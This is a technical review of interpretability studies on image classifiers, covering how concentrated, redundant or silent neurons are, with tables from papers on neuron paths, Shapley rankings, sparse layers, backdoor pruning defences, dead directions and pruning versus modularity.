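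They then used the labels to find the modes that best matched a class, and removed the channels with the largest weights in those modes. For the "black widow" spider class, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widows but left other classes largely unaffected. In ResNet-50, 2% is about 20 channels in a layer of 1,024 or 41 in a layer of 2,048. Across all classes, removing channels chosen by contribution modes did this more efficiently than removing channels chosen by activation modes. The effect became much stronger between the sixth and seventh blocks.

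Melander and colleagues apparently chose and tested the channels on the same validation set, so these effects may be somewhat inflated. The comparison with activations is more reliable because both methods had the same advantage.

They also did the reverse, keeping only the selected channels, and the resulting networks could accurately classify only the chosen class. This is weaker evidence, because a damaged network that labeled every picture "black widow" would also classify every black widow correctly and everything else incorrectly.

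### Weaker results in vision transformers

The same procedure gave weaker results in ViT-B. In each block, Melander and colleagues measured contributions in the hidden units of the MLP, the attention component, and the signal on the residual connection after the block. Contributions were again sparser than activations in all three. However, sparsity fell over the early blocks before increasing towards the end, instead of rising steadily. In the MLPs, it came close to its maximum and then dropped in the last block.

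Given that near-maximum value, a handful of neurons may supply nearly all of a late MLP's contribution, but that contribution is small. Removing the entire MLP from one block lowered performance by only about 10%, because the residual connection carries the signal past it. For the same reason, completeness does not hold for the MLP or attention measurements.

Removing selected units from the residual signal had the clearest effects. When Melander and colleagues chose units by contribution, performance fell more on the target class than on other classes, especially in late blocks. When they chose units by activation in the deeper half of the network, performance fell more on the other classes. They infer that some of the units most active for a class work against it, like inhibitory cells in the brain.

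Their way of summing offers a partial alternative. They treated a transformer's patches like the positions of a convolutional map, and they warn that this may not suit a network without a convolution's built-in spatial structure. The standard ViT-B computes its logits from one extra token that it processes alongside the 196 patches. After the final block, the patch activations can no longer affect the logits, but they still dominate a sum over all 197 tokens. Contributions avoid this problem because the gradient at those patches is zero.

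### Influential paths of neurons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, searched for chains of MLP neurons with one neuron in each block. Their procedure starts at the first block, picks the neuron with the highest score, and then adds one neuron per block so that the joint score of the chain is as high as possible. With $\bar a_n$ for the activation of the chain's $n$-th neuron and $F$ for the probability of the correct class, the score is

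$$\sum_{n} \bar a_n \int_0^1 \sum_{l} \frac{\partial F(\alpha \bar a_1, \alpha \bar a_2, \dots)}{\partial a_l}\,d\alpha.$$

This method resembles Integrated Gradients, but it multiplies each activation by the gradients of all the neurons in the chain instead of just its own. The resulting score is not a share of the output, since its average in ViT-L/32 was 1.0086 and no probability can change by more than 1.

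Removing the chosen neurons is a better test of whether they matter. Wang and colleagues zeroed the neurons on each image's path and, for comparison, the most active neuron in each block. They also doubled the activations on the path. MAE-B/16 has nearly the same structure as ViT-B/16 but first learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images. The table gives changes in ImageNet accuracy in percentage points.

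| Network | Neurons on the path | Path removed | Most active neurons removed | Path doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 12 of 36,864 | −2.40 | +0.07 | +2.04 |
| ViT-B/32 | 12 of 36,864 | −3.81 | −0.15 | +3.06 |
| ViT-L/32 | 24 of 98,304 | −5.28 | +0.16 | +5.02 |
| MAE-B/16 | 12 of 36,864 | −26.50 | −2.80 | +7.28 |

Removing the most active neurons made almost no difference in the three ViTs, so a large activation is a poor guide to influence in those models. The path neurons had a real effect even though they are a tiny fraction of the network. However, the search uses the correct answer to pick a new path for each image. The gain from doubling is therefore not usable in practice, and the losses reflect how much 12 or 24 neurons chosen with that knowledge can harm the classification of a single image.

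Which layers hold the most influential neurons also depends on training. Wang and colleagues scored neurons individually and kept the top five for each image. The distribution of these neurons across layers in MAE-B/16 was almost the reverse of the distribution in ViT-B/16.

Paths for images of the same class often shared neurons, and similar classes had similar paths. Wang and colleagues used this to prune the network separately for each class. They identified five neurons per block from 40 images of the class, zeroed all other MLP neurons, and tested on the remaining 10 images. Accuracy was 54.1%, compared with 53.2% when they kept the five most active neurons instead.

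They conclude that most neurons in these networks are redundant. Their test has the same weakness as the test that kept only the black widow channels, because each pruned network was tested only on images of the class it was pruned for. Keeping more than five neurons per block lowered accuracy, which is hard to explain if the test measures how much of the classifier's ability remains. It would make sense if the retained neurons shift the output towards their own class for almost any image.

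### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, ranked neurons across a whole network by their effect on accuracy over many images. The method removes neurons one after another in a random order, notes how much performance falls at each removal, and averages each neuron's share over many orders. If $V(S)$ is the performance with only the neurons in $S$ intact, and $S_\pi$ is the set still intact after neuron $i$ has gone in order $\pi$, its value is

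$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[V(S_\pi \cup \{i\}) - V(S_\pi)\big].$$

This gives credit to neurons that back each other up. If a classification fails only when two neurons are both removed, whichever is removed second causes the failure, so each receives half the credit.

Ghorbani and Zou applied the method to Inception-v3, a descendant of GoogLeNet with 17,216 filters (channels) before its output layer. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its mean. They ranked the filters on half of ImageNet's validation images and tested the ranking on the other half.

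| Filters removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| 20 at random | no change |
| 10 highest-ranked | 38% |
| 20 highest-ranked | 8% |
| 30 highest-ranked | about chance |
| Roughly 1,700 at random | network no longer works |

The collapse in accuracy after 20 removals is convincing because the ranking and the test used separate images. But the last row suggests that the other filters are not idle. A random tenth of the network contains, on average, only three of the 30 highest-ranked filters. Losing those three should leave a good deal of accuracy, since accuracy was still 38% after the top ten were removed. Most of the damage in that row must therefore come from removing many filters with low individual values together.

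Overall, the 100 highest-ranked filters tended to be in early layers. To find filters that mattered for a single class, Ghorbani and Zou excluded the 20% with the most effect on overall accuracy and ranked the rest by how well the network recognised that class. These class-specific filters were more common in deeper layers. For each of the four classes they present (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell), removing 40 such filters drastically reduced recognition of the class and left overall accuracy intact. For carousels, removing 10 filters lowered accuracy to 20% and removing 20 lowered it to 8%, though each class had only 25 test images, so 8% is two images.

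Choosing filters by the size of their response or by neuron conductance, an extension of Integrated Gradients to hidden neurons, was less effective in these class experiments. Reducing overall accuracy to chance took about twice as many filters when they were ranked by conductance as when they were ranked by Shapley value.

Training with dropout did not remove the dependence on a few filters. Ghorbani and Zou trained two copies of SqueezeNet, a small network, to identify gender from photographs of faces. The copy trained with dropout could lose almost half its filters, starting with the lowest-ranked, with little harm to its performance, but removing the 30 highest-ranked filters still ruined it.

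### Sparse final layers

Another way to find out how many neurons an output needs is to train the output layer to use as few as possible. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) froze the rest of a ResNet-50 and fitted a new final layer with a penalty that drives most weights to exactly zero. The resulting ImageNet classifier was accurate with only about 20 of the 2,048 neurons used for each class.

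They then tested the ordinary (dense) final layer and the sparse one with only part of their weights. For each class, they kept either the ten neurons with the largest weights or all the others. The table shows accuracy in percent. The adversarially trained network learned to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its images. Places-10 contains ten classes of scenes.

| Network and data | Final layer | All neurons | Ten largest weights | All the others |
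|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | dense | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | sparse | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained, ImageNet | dense | 61.2 | 29.0 | 34.7 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained, ImageNet | sparse | 60.0 | 45.8 | 19.8 |
| ResNet-50, Places-10 | dense | 83.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 |
| ResNet-50, Places-10 | sparse | 77.4 | 77.4 | 10.0 |

In the sparse ImageNet layer, ten neurons per class provide nearly all of the classifier's accuracy, and it fails without them. In the dense layer, ten neurons per class reach 58.5% accuracy and the other 2,038 reach 55.2%, so each set carries a large part of the information, and much of it must overlap. On Places-10, either set alone comes within about two percentage points of the full layer's accuracy.

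Both output layers take the same 2,048 activations as input, so the contrast shows that concentration depends partly on the weights learned in training. A few neurons can therefore be sufficient for a class even if they are not the ones the original classifier depends on. Selecting neurons by weight also doesn't account for how often each one fires.

The sparse layer uses 20 neurons per class, and each class can use a different set. With 1,000 classes, the layer has about 20,000 nonzero weights, an average of nearly ten for each of the 2,048 neurons. Most of these neurons could be in use for at least one class.

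### Random subsets of the last hidden layer

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) found that a random sample of a layer's neurons is usually enough to classify images well, which suggests that the information isn't confined to particular neurons. They took networks trained on ImageNet, kept a random subset of the last hidden layer, and trained a new output layer on those neurons for another set of images. With 20% of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50's last hidden layer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 5% of the accuracy with all of them. Different random subsets gave nearly the same result.

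Diffused redundancy is measured as the share of neurons one can discard at random while keeping a chosen fraction of the full layer's accuracy, which is 90% in the table. Flowers has 102 classes and Pets has 37.

| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
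| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

Redundancy depends heavily on the task. ResNet-50 needs only about 205 neurons for CIFAR-10 but about 1,640 for Flowers. Redundancy also depends on the width of the layer. All four networks need roughly 100 to 200 neurons for CIFAR-10, although the widest layer is more than ten times as wide as the narrowest. Nanda and colleagues also tested versions of ResNet-50 with narrower final hidden layers and found that redundancy decreased as the layer shrank. In a layer of eight neurons, almost all were necessary.

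Random subsets may succeed because each neuron mixes many of the same underlying signals. Nanda and colleagues compared $k$ random neurons with the first $k$ principal components, the $k$ directions that capture the most variation in the layer. When $k$ was above about 20% of the layer's width, the random neurons did almost as well. Dropout and a penalty on correlated activations had almost no effect on this redundancy.

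The new tasks are mostly easier than ImageNet, and the smaller ones do not need everything the layer represents. This explains only part of the pattern, because Nanda and colleagues also report it on ImageNet itself and on Places. Retraining matters more for the comparison with removal experiments. The new output layer can put larger weights on the neurons that remain, whereas the remaining filters in Inception-v3 kept their original weights.

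As Nanda and colleagues discarded more neurons, accuracy fell mainly in a few classes, so the small average losses understate the losses in those classes.

### One image, one class and all images

A hypothetical layer shows how contributions can be both concentrated and redundant. The layer has 1,000 neurons, and the classifier has 100 equally common classes. Each class has ten neurons that fire only on images of that class. These neurons all fire equally strongly on every such image, and each adds the same amount to the class's logit.

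Each of the 100 classes has its own ten neurons among the 1,000. On any one image, ten neurons supply the entire logit, and the Hoyer index is 0.93. Removing those ten eliminates accuracy on their class but lowers overall accuracy by only one point. Averaged over all images, the 1,000 neurons contribute equally, so the index is 0. If a researcher keeps only 200 neurons, chosen at random, about 89 classes retain at least one of their ten. Accuracy stays near 90%, and almost all the losses are in the 11 or so classes that have no neurons left.

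Real layers are less tidy, but the published measurements also differ in which images they cover. CODEC's sparsity values describe single images. The black widow and carousel experiments each remove neurons for one class, and the sparse final layer's 20 neurons are also a count for one class. Nanda and colleagues measure accuracy over all the images of a task. A small number in one of these measurements does not imply a small number in the others, and CODEC's count of principal components suggests that late layers use different combinations of channels for different classes.

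The made-up layer's ten neurons hold all the evidence for their class, whereas in Wong and colleagues' dense layer the remaining 2,038 neurons did almost as well as the top ten. The made-up layer also has no neurons that every class needs, so it cannot reproduce the collapse in Inception-v3's accuracy after 20 filters were removed. Ghorbani and Zou ranked filters across every layer, and the highest-ranked were more often in early layers, whose output is used to recognize many classes. Nanda and colleagues sampled the last hidden layer, which is followed only by the output weights, and they retrained those weights.

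This also reconciles two findings about depth that seem to conflict. In ResNet-50, contributions on a single image are less concentrated in early layers than in late ones, yet Inception-v3's most critical filters tend to be early. An early filter may contribute only modestly to each image's score, but if it does so on nearly every image, removing it can have a large total effect. A late filter can supply most of the score for zebras but have no effect on the other 999 classes.

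None of these studies ranks a layer's neurons by both activation and contribution and reports how well the two rankings agree. The transformer experiments come closest, but they concern the most active neurons. Researchers have largely not measured whether the least active neurons in a classifier also contribute the least to its output. The exception is dead neurons in the last hidden layer, whose contributions are zero by definition.

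## Tests of what silent neurons reveal about internal structure

There is experimental evidence against four inferences people might draw about a network from its silent neurons: that a neuron silent on the probe set is silent on all inputs, that low activation carries no information, that a network without dead neurons has no unused capacity, and that a sparse network is simple or modular. Some of this evidence is narrower than it first appears.

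### From a probe set to all images

If a neuron fires on a share $p$ of images, the chance that it stays silent on $N$ independent ones is $(1-p)^N$. The largest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of complete silence satisfies

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

If a neuron never fires on 50,000 test images, we can be 95% confident that it fires on fewer than about one in 16,700 images in general. With the 512 images that Dufort-Labbé and colleagues checked, the limit is one in 171. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a neuron that is silent on all 50 images of a class could still fire on almost 6% of that class.

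A neuron at the upper bound of one image in 16,700 would still fire about 60 times a day in a service that classified a million such photographs daily. The bound also applies only to a single neuron chosen in advance. Among 1,000 neurons that each fire at that rate, about 50 would be silent on all 50,000 images by chance. A bound that covers all 1,000 neurons at once, with the same confidence, is about 10 in 50,000, or one in 5,000.

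The images must be independent, so near-duplicates add little, and the 196 positions in a channel's map do not count as 196 images. The images must also be of the same kind as those the conclusions will cover. For example, testing only on pictures of fruit, however many, would not have shown what Truong and colleagues' "silent" neurons did on pictures of dogs.

### Planted behaviour in dormant neurons

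The inference fails most seriously when someone has deliberately given a network a behaviour that ordinary images never reveal. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, studied networks that work normally but give a wrong answer when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular pair of sunglasses. They reproduced three published attacks of this kind on networks that recognise faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. In the face network, some neurons in the last convolutional layer were dormant on clean images and active on images with the trigger.

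Liu and colleagues based a defence on this. They ran clean inputs through each network, ranked the neurons in its last convolutional layer by average activation, and deleted the least active first. They stopped once accuracy on clean inputs had fallen by more than 4%. They also tried retraining the network on clean inputs, with and without deleting neurons first. The table gives the share of triggered inputs on which the attack succeeded.

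| Network | Before and after deletion | Retraining only | Deletion, then retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 99% → 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% → 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 98% → 35% | 92% | 29% |

Any wrong answer on a triggered traffic sign counted as a success for the attack, which may explain part of the 35% and 29%.

Liu and colleagues argue that retraining is weak because clean inputs produce zero gradient for neurons they never activate, and so cannot change those neurons' weights. But retraining was enough to remove the planted behaviour from the face network. Perhaps the neurons responsible fired on a few clean images, or changes in earlier layers altered their inputs.

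A forewarned attacker can defeat the deletion defence, so a planted behaviour need not sit in dormant neurons.

The same experiment also provides the best argument for the original inference. The neurons deleted first were silent on both clean and triggered inputs, and deleting them affected neither accuracy nor the attack. The attack began to fail only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been deleted. Most of the quiet neurons therefore had no detectable role in either behaviour. In an ordinary network, nobody has given the quiet neurons a hidden function, so the share that matter on unusual inputs may be smaller still. The experiment shows that a silent neuron can have an important function, but it does not measure how often this happens.

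### Neurons needed only for rare content

A little-used neuron can matter later even if nobody has planted anything in the network. In *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks* (November 2026), Jin and Li compared deleting such neurons with setting them aside.

They trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons on a series of 500 tasks drawn from five kinds of small greyscale image. For the next 1,500 tasks, the images were mostly handwritten digits and letters. Cursive Japanese characters appeared in only one task out of 20, and the other two kinds never returned. During this second phase, Jin and Li repeatedly scored each neuron by how much the next layer used it:

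$$n_i = \sum_j n_j\,\frac{\bar a_i\,|W_{ij}|}{\sum_k \bar a_k\,|W_{kj}|}.$$

Here $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's average activation and $W_{ij}$ is its weight to neuron $j$ in the next layer. The calculation starts from equal scores at the outputs and works backwards. The scores in each layer add up to a fixed budget, and a smaller budget leaves a smaller network. Jin and Li call a neuron "starving" if a running average of its score falls below a threshold. An active neuron can also be starving if later layers make little use of it.

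In one version, starving neurons were deleted. In the other, the original neurons kept their weights but took no part in the computation. At regular intervals, the program estimated the score each would receive if restored, and restored it if that score reached the layer's average. The table gives accuracy on the Japanese characters late in the second phase, as the difference in percentage points from the same network trained normally at full size.

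| Optimiser and budget | Starving neurons deleted | Starving neurons set aside | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, 100 | +4.3 | +8.1 | 3.8 |
| Adam, 50 | +0.8 | +5.4 | 4.6 |
| SGD, 100 | −1.5 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| SGD, 50 | −5.0 | −2.8 | 2.2 |

Setting neurons aside preserved 1.2 to 4.6 more points of accuracy on the rare content and did not change accuracy on the common content. The neurons also tended to return when the rare content did. With Adam, a task with Japanese characters brought back 122 to 151 neurons, while a task with common content brought back 3 to 8. The scoring rule was not given the task type.

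The figures under Adam are positive partly because the baseline, the full-size network, performed poorly. Its accuracy on the Japanese characters fell from 87.3% to 72.4% during the second phase, and more than 90% of the neurons in two of its three hidden layers became inactive.

Part of the benefit also comes from having more neurons in use, because the version that set neurons aside needed 7 to 12 percentage points more computation. At equal computation, its advantage was about 2.5 to 3.6 points with Adam and about one point or less with SGD. Under SGD, a smaller network trained from scratch on all the tasks kept the rare content better than either version. Deletion therefore lost the rare content because it removed what those particular neurons had already learned, not because the content required the extra neurons.

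In a separate series of tasks, Jin and Li's score was a fairly good guide to which neurons could be removed at a given moment. Deleting the lowest-scoring quarter of a layer lowered accuracy by at most 0.65 points, compared with 1.1 to 5.3 points for a random quarter. Removal causes problems when the content later changes back. The size of that effect in a modern classifier is unknown, since these were small fully connected networks and each comparison had five repetitions.

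### When a low activation carries information

Suppose a neuron computes $\max(0,\, 2 - s)$, where $s$ is the output of an earlier neuron that detects dog snouts. It outputs 2 when there is no snout and zero when the snout detector responds strongly, so a zero is evidence that the image contains a snout.

A neuron's silence is more informative when the neuron usually fires. If it fires on a share $p$ of images, its silence on an image provides $-\log_2(1-p)$ bits of information. This is 6.6 bits for a neuron that fires on 99% of images and about 0.015 bits for one that fires on 1%. A dead neuron provides no information on its probe set, because its output never varies.

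Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, looked for neurons like the snout example in trained classifiers. They say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation:

$$f_j(x \text{ with the concept}) < f_j(x \text{ without it}).$$

A network can produce this effect with a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept, plus something else that keeps the sum positive when the concept is missing. Hesse and colleagues confirmed that training can produce the effect when they taught a tiny network to tell whether an image contained a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive connection from a channel that responded to red and blue, and a negative one from a channel that responded to green.

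For ImageNet classifiers, the researchers took each neuron in the last layer before the classifier's output and found the 100 images that activated it most. They then searched for small image patches that activated it least, and pasted one into a random corner of each image. As a control, they pasted random patches instead. The table gives average activations, which can be negative because they were measured before any ReLU. The last column counts neurons for which the difference from random patches was statistically significant.

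| Network | Original images | Random patch | Least activating patch | Neurons affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 512 of 512 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 2,036 of 2,048 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | 615 of 768 |

Hesse and colleagues found that the effect varied with depth. In the blocks they tested from ResNet-50's first and last stages, the least activating patches reduced activations by between two-thirds and four-fifths relative to random patches. In the two middle stages, the reduction was only about 15% to 25%. They suggest that the absence of simple patterns is useful in early layers and the absence of whole object parts is useful near the output, while the middle layers mostly build features from what is present.

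In ResNet-50, the suppressing patches often came from classes similar to the one a channel supported. For example, a channel that helped identify border collies responded less when the image contained parts of a Leonberger, another dog breed. Such suppression would help separate classes that share most of their features, although the examples were chosen by hand.

The count of 2,036 channels is less surprising than it sounds, because Hesse and colleagues selected the patches that produced the lowest activations, and almost any neuron with both positive and negative incoming weights will have some patches that lower its output. Statistical significance also does not show whether the drop matters to the classification.

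They tested separately whether suppressing a channel changes the classification, using ImageNet images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. For each image, they found the channel that mattered most to the answer and pasted the eight patches that activated it least around the border. This changed the answer for 84% of images, compared with 8% for random patches. But the patches can also add evidence for other classes, as when one shows part of another dog. When they prevented any neuron's activation from rising above its original level, leaving only the suppression, the least activating patches changed the answer for 8.2% of images, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Suppression therefore affects classifications, but most of the 84% came from evidence that the patches added. Using patches for more than one channel might increase the effect of suppression.

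Hesse and colleagues trained a network on skin images in which every benign lesion appeared beside a coloured patch and no malignant one did. A standard correction discouraged the network from treating the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. When they added patches to malignant images, the corrected network identified only 17% of them as malignant, because it had also learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Discouraging both uses raised the figure to 43%.

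A typical dormant neuron is still uninformative. The patch experiments began with the images that activated each neuron most and measured how far its activation fell, so they concern neurons that are normally active on those images. When a neuron is silent on 99% of images, its silence on one more provides very little information.

### Unused directions without dead neurons

A layer can have spare capacity that a count of dead neurons misses, even if every neuron in it fires. Suppose three neurons, none of them dead, satisfy $a_3 = a_1 + a_2$ on every image. Deleting the third neuron and adding its outgoing weights to those of each of the other two would leave every later sum unchanged.

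Such a combination is a direction in the layer's activation space. Zhou and colleagues' random rotations also produced directions that mix neurons, but a random direction will almost never be dead, so finding a dead one requires a targeted search.

Shirodkar (2026), in *Measuring Dead Directions*, a study from July 2026, searches for them in trained networks. The method looks for combinations that hardly vary or receive hardly any gradient, and uses them to construct a direction $u$ in the space of the network's weights. It then moves the weights a distance $t$ along $u$ and measures how sensitive the output probabilities have become to further movement. This sensitivity, called the directional Fisher information, should grow as

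$$u^{\top} F(\theta_0 + t u)\, u \;\propto\; t^{\,2(k-1)},$$

where $\theta_0$ is the trained network's weights and $k$ is the order of the dead direction.

The expected value of $k$ depends on the activation function. If a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have both shrunk to zero, increasing both in proportion to $t$ makes its activation grow as $t$ and its effect on the next layer grow as $t \times t = t^2$, so $k = 2$. Squared ReLU squares the ReLU's output, so the activation grows as $t^2$ and the effect as $t^3$, giving $k = 3$. A direction that is merely unimportant would not normally follow the predicted curve.

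Shirodkar trained a small six-block vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes, using two activation functions and two strengths of weight decay, with three repetitions of each. Concentration measures how closely a dead direction aligns with individual neurons, from near 0 if it mixes many neurons to near 1 if it belongs to single neurons.

| Network | Dead directions | Concentration | Order, predicted → measured |
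|---|---|---|---|
| Squared ReLU, weaker decay (0.1) | 4 | 0.07 | 3 → 3.00 |
| Squared ReLU, stronger decay (0.2) | 2 | 0.34 | 3 → 3.00 |
| GELU, weaker decay (0.1) | 14 | 0.59 | 2 → 2.02 |
| GELU, stronger decay (0.2) | 100 | 0.76 | 2 → 2.03 |

The measured orders match the predictions closely, which is good evidence that these directions are dead. With squared ReLU and the weaker weight decay, the dead directions are mixtures of many neurons, so checking neurons one at a time would miss them. Shirodkar also trained a small convolutional network with 12 channels to imitate one with four. Some of the spare capacity died, usually in directions that combined several channels. The 12-channel network predicted numbers from random 8 by 8 images, so it was not an ordinary classifier.

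However, the condition in the table with by far the most dead directions has a concentration of 0.76, so checking individual neurons there should find much of the unused capacity. The strongest mixing occurred with squared ReLU, which standard image classifiers don't use, and involved only four directions. The optimiser also matters. In a small squared-ReLU network trained to imitate another network, Adam left the dead directions on single neurons in all three runs, while AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay, left a mixture in one of three.

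Some dead directions are not spare capacity at all. Shirodkar examined a DINOv2 vision transformer adapted to CIFAR-100 and found no neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights had both come close to zero. It did have dead directions, but they came from the architecture. Layer normalisation, for example, first adjusts a list of activations to values $n_i$ that add up to zero, then applies a learned scale and shift, $x_i = \gamma_i n_i + \beta_i$. It follows that

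$$\sum_i \frac{x_i}{\gamma_i} = \sum_i n_i + \sum_i \frac{\beta_i}{\gamma_i} = \sum_i \frac{\beta_i}{\gamma_i},$$

which is the same for every image. The combination on the left never varies, however the network was trained. It would be misleading to describe that as capacity the network had failed to use.

The method also needs a detector to propose each direction, so it may miss some of a network's unused directions. Finding no dead neurons does not determine how much spare capacity a network has, and Shirodkar's measurements do not establish how much a typical large classifier has.

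### Sparse networks and simple computation

A network can be sparse because few of its neurons fire or because few of its weights are nonzero. Sparse firing may not mean that the network consists of small, separate parts, though either kind of sparsity might seem to imply it. In Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto's CIFAR-100 networks, nearly every late neuron was silent for some classes, but the average neuron still fired for about 44 of the 100.

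In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested the inference for weights, mainly on DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of its weights, mostly with Wanda, which removes weights that are small or receive weak inputs. Zhang then trained the pruned networks further to recover accuracy, and gave an unpruned copy the same training to separate its effects from those of pruning.

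Zhang measured modularity by treating the neurons in each MLP as points connected by weights and dividing them into groups. The modularity gap compares the amount of weight between groups in the real network with the amount in copies whose weights have been shuffled. A larger gap means the real network divides into groups more cleanly than the shuffled copies do.

To measure how complicated a decision is, Zhang searched for a class circuit: a small set of components that can reproduce the network's decisions about one class when every other component is fixed at its average activation. The components, or nodes, include MLP neurons and parts of the attention mechanism, 74,160 in all. The search gives each node a score $m_i$, keeps the node if the score is positive, and minimises

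$$\text{disagreement with the full network} + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(m_i),$$

where $\sigma$ here is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1, so the second term roughly counts the nodes kept. Because a less accurate circuit can be smaller, Zhang trimmed the circuits for each class until they reproduced their own networks equally well. The table gives averages over 100 classes for the networks retrained on labelled images.

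| Measure | Unpruned | 70% of weights removed | 90% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Nodes in a class circuit | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Share of remaining weights in a circuit | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Nodes shared by nearly all circuits, relative to circuit size | 0.177 | 0.184 | 0.197 |

Pruning made the weights up to four times as modular by this measure, but the circuits became slightly larger and no more separate. Further training without pruning left the modularity gap at 0.27 and enlarged the circuits by only 0.24 percentage points, so the extra training does not account for either change. Much of the increase in modularity came from the positions of the removed weights, since the gap at 70% pruning fell from 0.54 to 0.33 when the shuffled copies kept the same pattern of missing weights.

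A search can find a set of nodes that happens to give the right answers, so Zhang tested whether the circuits correspond to anything real. He pruned 70% of the weights without retraining and then restored some of them. Restoring the weights inside a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage to the network's confidence in the correct answer, summed over all classes. Restoring the same number from other classes' circuits or from random sets of nodes undid at most 42%. For the American alligator, accuracy fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% when Zhang restored the weights in its circuit.

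A more serious objection is that the test may be unfair to pruned networks, which may need larger circuits only because they tolerate less interference. Fixing a random 10% of nodes at their averages left the unpruned network with 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-pruned network with about half and the 90%-pruned network with almost none. Zhang repeated the search for 20 classes, replacing the excluded nodes' activations with ones from other images. One 70%-pruned network still had larger circuits than the unpruned network, but the difference for a 90%-pruned network was no longer clear. The pruned networks' circuits were not clearly smaller in any version of the test.

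The result also depends on how circuit size is measured. By number of weights, circuits in the pruned networks were about three and nine times smaller. They did not take up a smaller share of the remaining weights, so Zhang attributes the reduction to the removal of weights throughout the network. Someone tracing every connection by hand would still have fewer to trace.

The strongest opposing evidence comes from language models. Zhang cites experiments by Gao and colleagues, who kept most weights at zero during training instead of removing them afterwards. For simple tasks, the resulting circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Zhang suggests that a network trained with few weights can organise its computation around that limit, while pruning removes weights from a computation already in place. Training the same vision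 transformer with sparse weights from the start would test this.
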